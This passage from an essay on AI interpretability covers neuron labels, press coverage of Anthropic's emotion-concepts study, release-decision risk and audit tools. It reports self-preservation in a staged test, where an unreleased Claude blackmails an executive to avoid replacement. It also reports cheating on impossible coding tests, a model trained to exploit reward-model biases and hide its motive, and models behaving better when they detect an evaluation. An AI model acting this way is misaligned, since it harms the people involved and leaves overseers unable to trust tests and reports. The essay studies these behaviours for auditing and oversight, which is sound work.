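Cammarata extends the argument to language models. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron starts responding to related inputs during training. His example is a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last examples would think they were unrelated.

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is one side of a neuron, its positive or its negative activations, so the figure does not mean that 90% of neurons have a single meaning. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

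Readers have compared this figure with the 1.7% that an OpenAI project he started reported in 2023, but thezvi points out that the two figures come from different models and different ways of judging a neuron. The Hindustan Times article gives a closer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and with the help of modern AI tools judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning. Chance in the choice of neurons could shift that figure by about four percentage points either way. The rest of the increase must come from better tools, a looser idea of "one meaning", or both.

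Cammarata acknowledges how much depends on that idea. One of his examples is a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates, more weakly, on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. An analyst could count that as one meaning or as several. The percentage depends on the rule for counting meanings and on how weak an activation the analyst includes. In small samples where he considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

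IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The rule for counting meanings has the same role here as the program that turned Mahale's circuits into statements, and the same check would help. Reporting the percentage under several reasonable rules would show readers how much it changes.

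According to the Hindustan Times article, Nanda also doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might have a sinister role when it is active alongside one for socks. Labeling each neuron correctly would not reveal that role.

Most neuron labels describe what activates the neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two Anthropic researchers, instead studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. They tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote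 the Gospel of John. Its automatic label, which describes the text that activates it, does not mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap's 1% does not confirm Cammarata's 90%, because it measures how often a neuron adds two concepts in a single case, and a neuron could pass that test while having different roles in different texts. Both results do suggest that neurons are more readable than researchers had assumed. If so, analysts have one fewer choice to make, because neurons are already part of the model and nobody has to pick the size of an autoencoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and used them to trace circuits.

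### Labels that fail on other text

A label can also fit the text it was based on but not fit other text. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset the researcher searched. A neuron that seems to stand for song titles in one collection may seem to stand for something else in another, because different passages activate it most. Shone and Dunlap list this among the findings that turned researchers away from neurons.

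Newer work tests labels by using them to make predictions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion study to Cammarata's essay, AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also used the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Because these passages were written after the descriptions, they are strong evidence that the descriptions hold beyond the examples they were based on.

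Random text is an easy comparison, though. Suppose a neuron is described as responding to "mentions of Colorado". That description will separate passages about Colorado from random ones almost perfectly, but so would "mentions of American states". Testing the neuron on passages about Utah would show which description is right. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron that also has a rare mode connected with tornadoes, which a test on random text would seldom trigger.

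Strong activations also get better descriptions than weak ones. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron exerts most of its influence at the extremes of its range, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

A small average loss can hide a large effect on a few unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire's two publications, testingthewaters (2026) notes that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to find and anticipate problematic behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail in those situations, and the only way to find out is to test them on unusual inputs.

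### The same sentence in other words

Even a small change in wording can alter an interpretation. Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied this effect in sparse autoencoders and transcoders, networks that imitate a block of neurons using a few active features.

Both kinds stand in for part of the model, and researchers read the features of the stand-in as if they were the model's own. Ladner and Althoff, in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a safety auditor who sees features for cultivating a pathogen and blocks a request. When the request is reworded slightly, the main features concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets it through.

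They tested stand-ins for five families of open models with three degrees of rewording. The mildest replaced one word with a dictionary synonym, the next replaced every content word before the target word, and the strongest had a language model rephrase the sentence. Each time, they listed the 20 most active features before and after the rewording, then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one.

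For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, this overlap averaged 0.37 across layers after one word was replaced with a synonym and 0.13 after a full rephrasing, equivalent to keeping about 11 and 5 of the 20 features. The overlap was much higher for Gemma 2 2B's autoencoder, at 0.78 and 0.54, or about 18 and 14 features. An auditor should therefore measure the stability of the autoencoder in use.

A changed list of features is not necessarily an error, because the model's behavior may have changed too. GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21% of the mildest rewordings. Dictionary synonyms do not always fit the sentence, so some of these rewordings probably altered its meaning. In such cases, a good stand-in should show different features.

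Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured how far a stand-in departs from the model itself. For each layer, they built a set of activations that covers the reworded versions of a sentence, and looked for the smallest number *δ* such that

|model's value − stand-in's value| ≤ *δ*

for every activation in the set and every number in the layer's output. A search for bad cases shows that *δ* must be at least a certain size. A formal verifier, a program that proves bounds on what a network can do, gives a size that it cannot exceed. In GPT-2, both bounds rose in the later layers, so the growing gap there is real and not a product of an over-cautious proof. Ladner and Althoff think that the later layers' stand-ins may be too inaccurate for meaningful interpretation.

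When they retrained GPT-2's autoencoder to take the verifier's bounds into account, the proven maximum error fell by about 90%, and the autoencoder used fewer features. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature would survive every rewording in the set. They attribute this mostly to the model's own fragility. Their proofs also cover one layer at a time, because the verifiers cannot yet handle a whole language model.

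### What to report

Mahale proposes a procedure, based on these findings, for anyone who files a claim. The analyst lists every choice and the options a competent colleague could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the fixed rule for turning results into a claim. The analyst then runs the combinations of options and reports how many support the most common claim, how often two combinations disagree, and how many gave no result under each option. Regulators need to check the list, since an analyst can make a claim look stable by leaving out options that would contradict it, but they do not have to decide which option is correct.

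Suppose the team with the truth direction has three plausible layers, two sets of training sentences, two kinds of probe and two sizes of intervention, which make 24 combinations. In 21 of them, or 87.5%, changing the activations along the direction changes the model's answers as claimed. That result is good enough if the team tolerates failure in 20% of combinations, but not if it tolerates only 10%. If all three failures came from the last of the three layers, the team should report that too, because it is useful to readers and they cannot work it out from the percentage.

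The team should set aside its test inputs before it names the direction, and include some for which a rival name predicts a different result. These could be false statements that most people believe for "truth", and cats without a V for the V-shape neuron. The team should also reword the test sentences and report separately the cases in which the model's answer stayed the same, since a change in the features there counts against the interpretation. It should report the inputs on which the claim failed in full, along with the rest, so that others can look for what the failures have in common.

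## Wording the claim for people who cannot check it

A full list of failed inputs helps another research team, but is of little use to a journalist, a member of parliament or a customer. Even other researchers cannot repeat the work on closed models, whose developers do not publish the parameters. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 is closed, so the public depends on Anthropic for nearly everything it knows about the model's activations.

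The philosopher John Hardwig analysed this kind of dependence in his 1985 article *Epistemic Dependence*. Someone who accepts an expert's word does not have the expert's evidence and might not understand it, but can have good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons. Hardwig argued that believing things on this basis is rational, and often more rational than relying on one's own judgement. Experts depend on one another in the same way. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have carried out the whole experiment alone.

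Sixteen researchers at Anthropic wrote *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that newspapers in several countries reported. Two of them built the software that produced the central measurements, one ran the blackmail experiments, and another worked out when the relevant activations rose and fell. Most of the co-authors therefore took parts of the study on trust, though they could have asked a colleague for the data. A newspaper reader has to trust the researchers, the company's press office and the journalist. If any of them overstates the claim, the reader ends up trusting experts about something for which no expert has evidence.

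### What Anthropic measured

Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, and told it never to name the emotion. They then recorded the residual stream about two-thirds of the way through the network as it processed the stories, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The resulting direction for "desperate" is how activations on stories about desperate characters typically differ from activations on emotional stories in general. Some of the directions also responded to things unrelated to emotion, so they removed the main patterns that appeared in neutral dialogues.

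Several checks suggest that the directions track more than emotional vocabulary. In one, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams varied. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less so.

The researchers also steered the model, which means they added a multiple of a direction to its activations or subtracted it. In their best-known experiment, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from its inbox that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction, at a strength of 5% of the activations' usual size, raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0%. The "calm" direction had the opposite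 effect. Adding it lowered the rate to 0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66%.

A second experiment used seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of runs when "desperate" was subtracted most strongly, and in about 70% when it was added most strongly.

This is good evidence for a claim about influence, the second rung of the ladder of mechanism claims. Adding "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so it is unlikely that any push of that size would have had the same effect. The evidence about what happens without steering is weaker. Across six versions of the scenario, with 50 runs of each, the "desperate" direction tended to be more active on the versions that led to more blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues note that this correlation is imperfect. The experiments do not show how much the direction contributes without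 steering.

Sofroniew and colleagues attach several caveats to their findings:

- The results do not imply that the model feels anything, and the study does not address whether a language model could.
- The same directions are active for the emotions of the user or of a character in a story, so they do not belong to Claude in particular.
- The directions follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words. The researchers found no lasting emotional state, although their method could have missed one.
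- Some influence from the way they generated the stories probably remains.

They nevertheless describe the model as exhibiting "functional emotions". By this they mean patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. The definition is clear, but people can easily quote the phrase without it.

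Specialists may also disagree about the phrase. Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, compares the findings with two functions of emotions in animals and people. The first is to interpret a situation in its context, and Gross finds partial support for this. He notes, though, that the directions in Claude are consistent and distinct, whereas neuroscientists find that the brain activity accompanying a human emotion varies. The second is to reorganise how the whole system works, including attention, the speed of decisions and motivation. Gross finds the evidence for this mixed, because the directions change Claude's output without producing that reorganisation. Anthropic's test for "functional" is therefore whether the behaviour resembles emotional behaviour, while Gross's test is more demanding.

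### From the paper to the headlines

The paper's title is careful to mention emotion concepts, which a model can represent without having emotions, much as a novelist can describe a murderer without being one. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* overstated its result in the title itself. The claim about Claude became stronger later, starting with a small change.

The blackmail experiment used an earlier, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues explain that the final version is too aware of evaluations to ever blackmail in this scenario. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Anthropic's post about the paper for general readers, leaves out this explanation. Anthropic wrote that the released model "rarely engages in this behavior" and referred readers to a longer safety document. Readers of the post would probably conclude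 that further training had mostly solved the problem. They would not learn, as readers of the paper would, that this test can no longer show what the model would do when it did not think it was being tested. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*, a report on an AI news site, repeats the post's wording.

The post also broadened the 22% claim, presenting it as the rate across a suite of similar scenarios when the paper gives it as the rate in one.

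Public accounts of the study described the directions in terms of neurons. In its post, Anthropic called them patterns of artificial "neurons", in quotation marks. *La IA Claude tendría "emociones" que afectan su forma de interactuar* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae, locates the emotional states in groups of artificial neurons. In *Furor por la revelación de Anthropic*, from another Argentine outlet, El Destape, Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the paper, speaks of "desperation neurons" that light up as the model fails its tests. A reader could easily picture a small part of Claude dedicated to desperation. The study found a direction across the whole residual stream, which is the same whether the desperate party is Claude, the user or someone in a story.

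The headlines differ in how much they qualify the claim. Infobae used a Spanish verb form that marks a claim as unconfirmed, put "emotions" in quotation marks and attributed the claim to Anthropic. El Destape announced a furore over the revelation that Claude "has" emotions, qualifying the claim only with the quotation marks. RBC-Ukraine's headline was *ШІ почне шантажувати людей?* ("Will AI start blackmailing people?"), a question that a staged test on an unreleased model cannot answer.

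All three outlets reported that the findings do not show consciousness, but El Destape and RBC-Ukraine left this until late in their articles. Infobae and El Destape also went further than the study, writing that the model cannot feel the emotions it represents and that these are not real. Sofroniew and colleagues say only that their results do not settle the question of machine experience, which they call open. El Destape's readers could conclude from the headline that Claude has emotions, or from the text that it cannot have any, and the study supports neither conclusion.

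### How explanations affect trust

Experiments on explanations give reasons to doubt that telling readers more about the mechanism would let them judge the claim for themselves.

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, asked 81 adults with no training in neuroscience, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts to rate explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations were good, and others were bad, for instance because they only restated the finding. Each also came in a second version with an irrelevant phrase about the brain, such as a mention of brain scans and the frontal lobes. The untrained adults and the students found explanations more satisfying when they mentioned the brain, especially if the explanations were bad. The experts did not share this preference. In 2016, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found that people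 also preferred explanations in other fields when they included irrelevant detail from a more basic science.

Those experiments deliberately used useless detail, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed people the real workings of a model in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula that multiplies each feature of an apartment, such as its floor area, by a fixed number and adds up the results. The formula used either two features or eight, and some participants saw the formula and its numbers while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same in every case, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from the presentation.

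In the first experiment, 1,250 people each practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve more. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the formula priced them far too high. People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what it would predict, so they did understand it. But they did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, even though the formula was more accurate than they were. People who could see how the formula worked were also less likely to correct the two bad predictions than people who could not.

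Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd layout of the apartments. In the last experiment, they gave some participants a note pointing out the unusual layouts, where the formula might fail, and the disadvantage of seeing the workings essentially disappeared. Their findings also suggest that people do better when they make their own estimate before seeing the model.

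Professionals can be misled as well. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to read written cases of acute respiratory failure and judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An AI model gave its own judgement on some cases, and 226 of the clinicians also saw an explanation of what the model had relied on. With an ordinary model and explanations, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' unaided performance. When the researchers made the model systematically biased, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not significantly reduce the loss. The explanations were supposed to help clinicians notice when a prediction rested on something irrelevant, and the usual argument for publishing claims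 about a model's mechanism is the same.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a more recent study in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors.

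Their figures on when radiologists followed the AI do not clearly support that conclusion. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for those who saw the plain diagnosis. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, followed the wrong first choice 80% of the time. Whether the explanation was correct had little effect in any group. Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may also come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this, but it was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format.

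None of these studies tested a sentence like "we found the direction for desperation". Participants in the apartment study could see the apartments and the whole formula, which was simple enough to check with a calculator. The radiologists read reasoning that GPT-4 had written out, which need not describe the computation behind its answer. Readers of a mechanism claim are usually worse placed, because they have no apartment or X-ray to compare with the explanation and seldom have training in the subject. Technical detail about activations is therefore unlikely to make them more discerning. The apartment study supports stating plainly where the finding is likely to fail, in a place where people will see it.

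### Telling lawmakers that the black box is open

In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, submitted written evidence to a UK House of Lords committee's inquiry into large language models. The firm argued for open-source AI, partly because academics can study such models without a company's permission. It also responded to the worry that AI models are black boxes whose reasoning nobody can inspect, writing that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue".

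The firm had already made the claim in a letter to President Biden, which it published in early November 2023. The signatories included the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; and the programmer John Carmack.

The research of the time did not support the claim. The most detailed account of a language model's behaviour was the circuit for indirect object identification, which was incomplete and covered one narrow task in a small model. In the same year as the letter, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that truth probes failed on simple negated sentences. Two years later, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that developers almost never understand the mechanisms their models learn. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies these mechanisms, told Scientific American that the inside of Claude 4 was "so messy and entangled that it takes a lot of work"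 to separate its parts.

In June 2024, after a journalist drew attention to the sentence on X, Carmack said he had not proofread the letter. He and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, both conceded on X that the claim was false. The sentence remained in the published letter and in the evidence on Parliament's website, so readers of those documents see the claim without the retraction.

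By Hardwig's argument, the signatures mattered because a legislator who cannot assess interpretability research can reasonably give weight to well-known computer scientists' endorsement of a statement about it. The endorsement deserves that weight only if the signatories considered the statement, and at least one had not read it closely.

At least one group of lawmakers, a House of Commons committee, did not accept that the problem was solved. According to Wired-Gov's summary of its May 2024 report, the committee called the black box perhaps the most far-reaching challenge of AI and recommended stronger testing of what AI models produce wherever nobody can follow their reasoning. It would have had less reason to ask for those tests if it had believed the firm's claim.

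### Rewriting one sentence

The article by RBC-Ukraine contains a sentence that shows how many errors can fit into a short account of an experiment. In translation, it states that when the model faced shutdown, "the 'despair' neurons flared so strongly that the AI chose to blackmail the user". Most of its phrases need changing:

| Wording | What the study supports |
|---|---|
| "the 'despair' neurons" | A direction in the activations, which the researchers computed from stories about desperate characters |
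| "flared so strongly that" | A correlation in ordinary runs, and a rise from 22% to 72% when the researchers strengthened the direction themselves |
| "the AI" | An earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic did not release |
| "chose to blackmail" | The model wrote a blackmailing email in some runs of a staged test |
| "the user" | An executive at a fictional company |

The word "despair" is harder to replace. *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, an article in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, uses the phrase "something like emotion", which is cautious but does not tell readers what the researchers measured. "Memory" needs no explanation because people have used the word for computers for decades without supposing that computers remember as people do. "Despair" has no such second meaning yet, so a writer who uses it for a model has to explain it each time. It is simpler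 to name the stories that the researchers used to find the direction. Telling readers that the model feels nothing would also go beyond the evidence.

A layperson also needs to know who ran the experiment and whether anyone else can repeat it. With these changes, the sentence becomes a paragraph:

> Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found a pattern of activity inside the model that is typical of stories about desperate people. They then ran a staged test in which an unreleased version of Claude played an office assistant and could blackmail a fictional manager who was about to replace it. It blackmailed the manager in 22% of runs, and in 72% when the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern. The public version does not blackmail anyone in this test, but the researchers think that is because it recognises such tests. The study does not show whether Claude feels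 anything. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Claude without Anthropic's help.

A headline can still include the intervention, the version and the source: "Strengthening a 'desperation' pattern made a test version of Claude blackmail more often, Anthropic finds." The first paragraph should give the 22% baseline rate, because without it readers may assume that the model never blackmailed anyone before the researchers intervened.

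## Deciding whether to release a system on the strength of the claim

A developer with a finished model must release it, change it or hold it back, even though the evidence about its internals will be incomplete. Suppose auditors search the model's activations for a mechanism that would make it sabotage its users' work. If they miss a mechanism that exists, the developer is falsely reassured and could release a model that harms many people. If they report one that does not exist, the false alarm delays a useful product. The developer therefore needs to know how much harm each mistake would do as well as how likely it is.

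### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument about it in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People would want great confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and much less confidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. How serious a mistake would be is partly an ethical question, so Rudner concluded that scientists have to make value judgements to do science.

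Richard Jeffrey objected in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The same hypothesis may matter to several decisions with different stakes, so no single verdict would suit them all. A batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus might be good enough for animals but not for children. On this view, an auditor should tell a developer that there is, say, a 1% chance of a dangerous mechanism, rather than call the model "safe". The developer could then allow a small trial and still refuse a public release.

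Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that it is right, and could be mistaken about that too. Jeffrey answered that being 90% confident in a hypothesis does not require accepting a second hypothesis about one's own confidence. His answer is most convincing when the probability comes from a long record, as it might for a vaccine test that laboratories have used thousands of times. Nobody has a comparable record for audits of neural networks.

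Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers at different times reported different numbers of tumours, because some slides were hard to classify. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes a false alarm about dioxins more likely and false reassurance less likely, so the pathologist's choice affects both risks before anyone calculates a probability.

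Auditors of AI systems make many such choices, including whether a feature with a vague label counts as a sign of deception. Mahale's 15,840 analyses of one task showed how much the result can depend on the choice among defensible settings. An auditor can still follow Jeffrey's advice and leave the decision to others, but a single probability would hide these choices. The decision-maker also needs to know how the figure would change if the auditor had classified the doubtful cases the other way.

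### A release decision in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Before testing, a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its model contains a dangerous mechanism. The auditors' method finds such a mechanism 60% of the time when one is present (its detection rate) and reports one 5% of the time when none is. The auditors run the method and find nothing.

To see what this result is worth, imagine 10,000 models in the same position. The mechanism is present in 200 of them, and the method misses it in 80. Of the other 9,800 models, 9,310 correctly get a clean result. The developer's model is therefore one of 9,390 with clean results, of which 80 are dangerous, so the risk has fallen from 2% to 0.85%. In general,

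risk after a clean result = *r*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*r*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*)],

where *r* is the risk before testing, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

Whether 0.85% is low enough depends on the stakes. Suppose that releasing a harmless model brings a benefit of 1, releasing a dangerous one does harm of 100, and holding a model back is worth 0. Release is then the better choice when

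1 − *p* > 100*p*,

where *p* is the remaining risk. That means *p* must be below 1/101, or just under 1%. The clean result would justify release, but only if the detection rate really is 60%:

| True detection rate | Dangerous models missed, out of 200 | Risk after a clean result | Average value of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 0.21% | +0.78 |
| 60% | 80 | 0.85% | +0.14 |
| 40% | 120 | 1.27% | −0.29 |
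| 20% | 160 | 1.69% | −0.71 |

A developer that believed the method's detection rate was 60% when it was 20% would release a model it should have held back. Release is justified only if the rate is above about 53%. The estimated risk before testing matters as much. If it had been 4%, a clean result from a method with a 60% detection rate would still have left a risk of 1.7%. If the harm were 1,000 times the benefit instead of 100 times, the method would have to find the mechanism more than 95% of the time to justify release.

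Detection rates are easy to overstate because researchers usually measure them on mechanisms they planted themselves. The lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested did well when a model was prompted to lie but much worse when it had learned to lie in training. A developer that measured its detection rate on prompted lies would overestimate how well it could detect lies learned in training.

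Positive findings are less sensitive to this error. The method with a 60% detection rate would flag 120 dangerous models and 490 harmless ones, so a flagged model would have a 20% chance of being dangerous. If the true detection rate were 20%, the chance would be 7.5%. Both figures are far above 1%, so the developer should hold a flagged model back in either case, even though most flagged models would be harmless.

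### Turning activations into text

Anthropic has used interpretability tools in its audits of new models before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. The tool uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, on the principle that a good description should contain enough information to recover what it describes.

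After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The sentences could still be false, because a description could help the reconstructor without accurately describing the model. The training doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

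The descriptions often contain errors. One for a rhyming couplet about a carrot quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were true more often than statements about specific details, and that statements repeated at several neighbouring words were more reliable than isolated ones. They could check this only for statements about the text, because nobody has a similar original to compare with statements about the model's reasoning. A central objection in the forum essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is that the verbaliser may invent the reasoning that an auditor wants to monitor.

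Anthropic's researchers treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian even before the prompt reached its one apparent clue, the word "vodka". The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. In another case, a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A separate method, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, supported this.

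The researchers can also change the model's activations by editing a description. For the couplet, the descriptions suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit" before it began the second line. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed related words in a description, then used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a direction in the activations. Adding this direction changed the rhyme about half the time. Some of the resulting lines were garbled, so the description probably captured part of the plan.

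In the Russian and calculator cases, the auditors were explaining behaviour they had already noticed. A release decision also depends on finding what nobody has noticed, and an experiment with a deliberately misaligned model gives some idea of how well the tool does this. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it had learned would earn high scores from reward models, which are programs that rate a language model's answers during training. The training material included an invented academic paper listing 52 supposed biases in these programs' scoring, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. An AI agent then investigated the model, and succeeded if it discovered the motive behind the odd behaviour.

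According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, agents with the new tool won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents with other interpretability tools won less than 3%. At a detection rate of 15%, a clean result in the invented release example would lower the risk only from 2% to 1.8%.

A real audit might do better than this because it has human experts, more tools and more time, and because the experiment gave no credit to agents that noticed the strange behaviour but missed the motive. It might do worse because the agents knew there was something to find. The researchers did not test a comparison model without the motive, so the result gives no false-alarm rate. Versions of the tool trained on a later layer did not reveal the motive. When agents could search the text that had planted the motive, ordinary search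 worked well and the new tool added nothing.

### Signs that a model registers a test

Auditors learn most of what they know about a model from its behaviour in staged tests. If the model behaves better because it detects that it is being tested, the tests will miss more problems than the auditors suppose. Auditors used to look for this by reading the model's written reasoning, but a model can detect a test without writing anything about it.

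Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the text tool to look for signs of test awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 did not put in writing. They took 50 random words from each response, generated a description for each word, and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. The tool flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. According to Anthropic's summary, the rate was 16% on a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, compared with below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

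These percentages depend on the rule that one suspicious description out of 50 is enough to flag a response. If the tool wrongly mentioned a test at one word in a thousand, the rule would flag about 5% of responses even if none showed real signs of awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran a null control on 50 coding sessions by Anthropic staff. The tool flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

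They also tested whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted it. On eleven evaluations, they had Claude rewrite the prompts to sound more natural, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. The measure stayed the same or fell on every evaluation, though some of the differences could have been due to chance.

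This supports using the tool to compare tests, but not to estimate how often a model recognizes that it is in one. A score of 20% does not mean that the model thought it was being tested in one response out of five. In the blackmail scenario, the tool flagged fewer responses than a reading of the model's written reasoning did, because the 50-word sample usually missed the short passage where the model mentioned a test.

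In an earlier case, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team then subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations and ran the tests again. The rate rose to about 8%. The team had only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so 8% is not a reliable estimate of how it behaves in ordinary use, but the result showed that 0% was not reliable either.

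Test awareness does not always make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that reason a great deal about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still of some use for comparing models. Auditors who find signs of test awareness still have to establish whether it makes the results look better or worse.

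### What the risk reports rested on

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models and lets METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, see unpublished material and write reviews. These documents show how much evidence about what happens inside a model has counted so far.

The first was a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a later catastrophe. In their summary, they support this with the capabilities and behaviour of Claude Opus 4 and the safeguards around it, but cite no evidence from the model's activations. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it could not carry out complex sabotage undetected.

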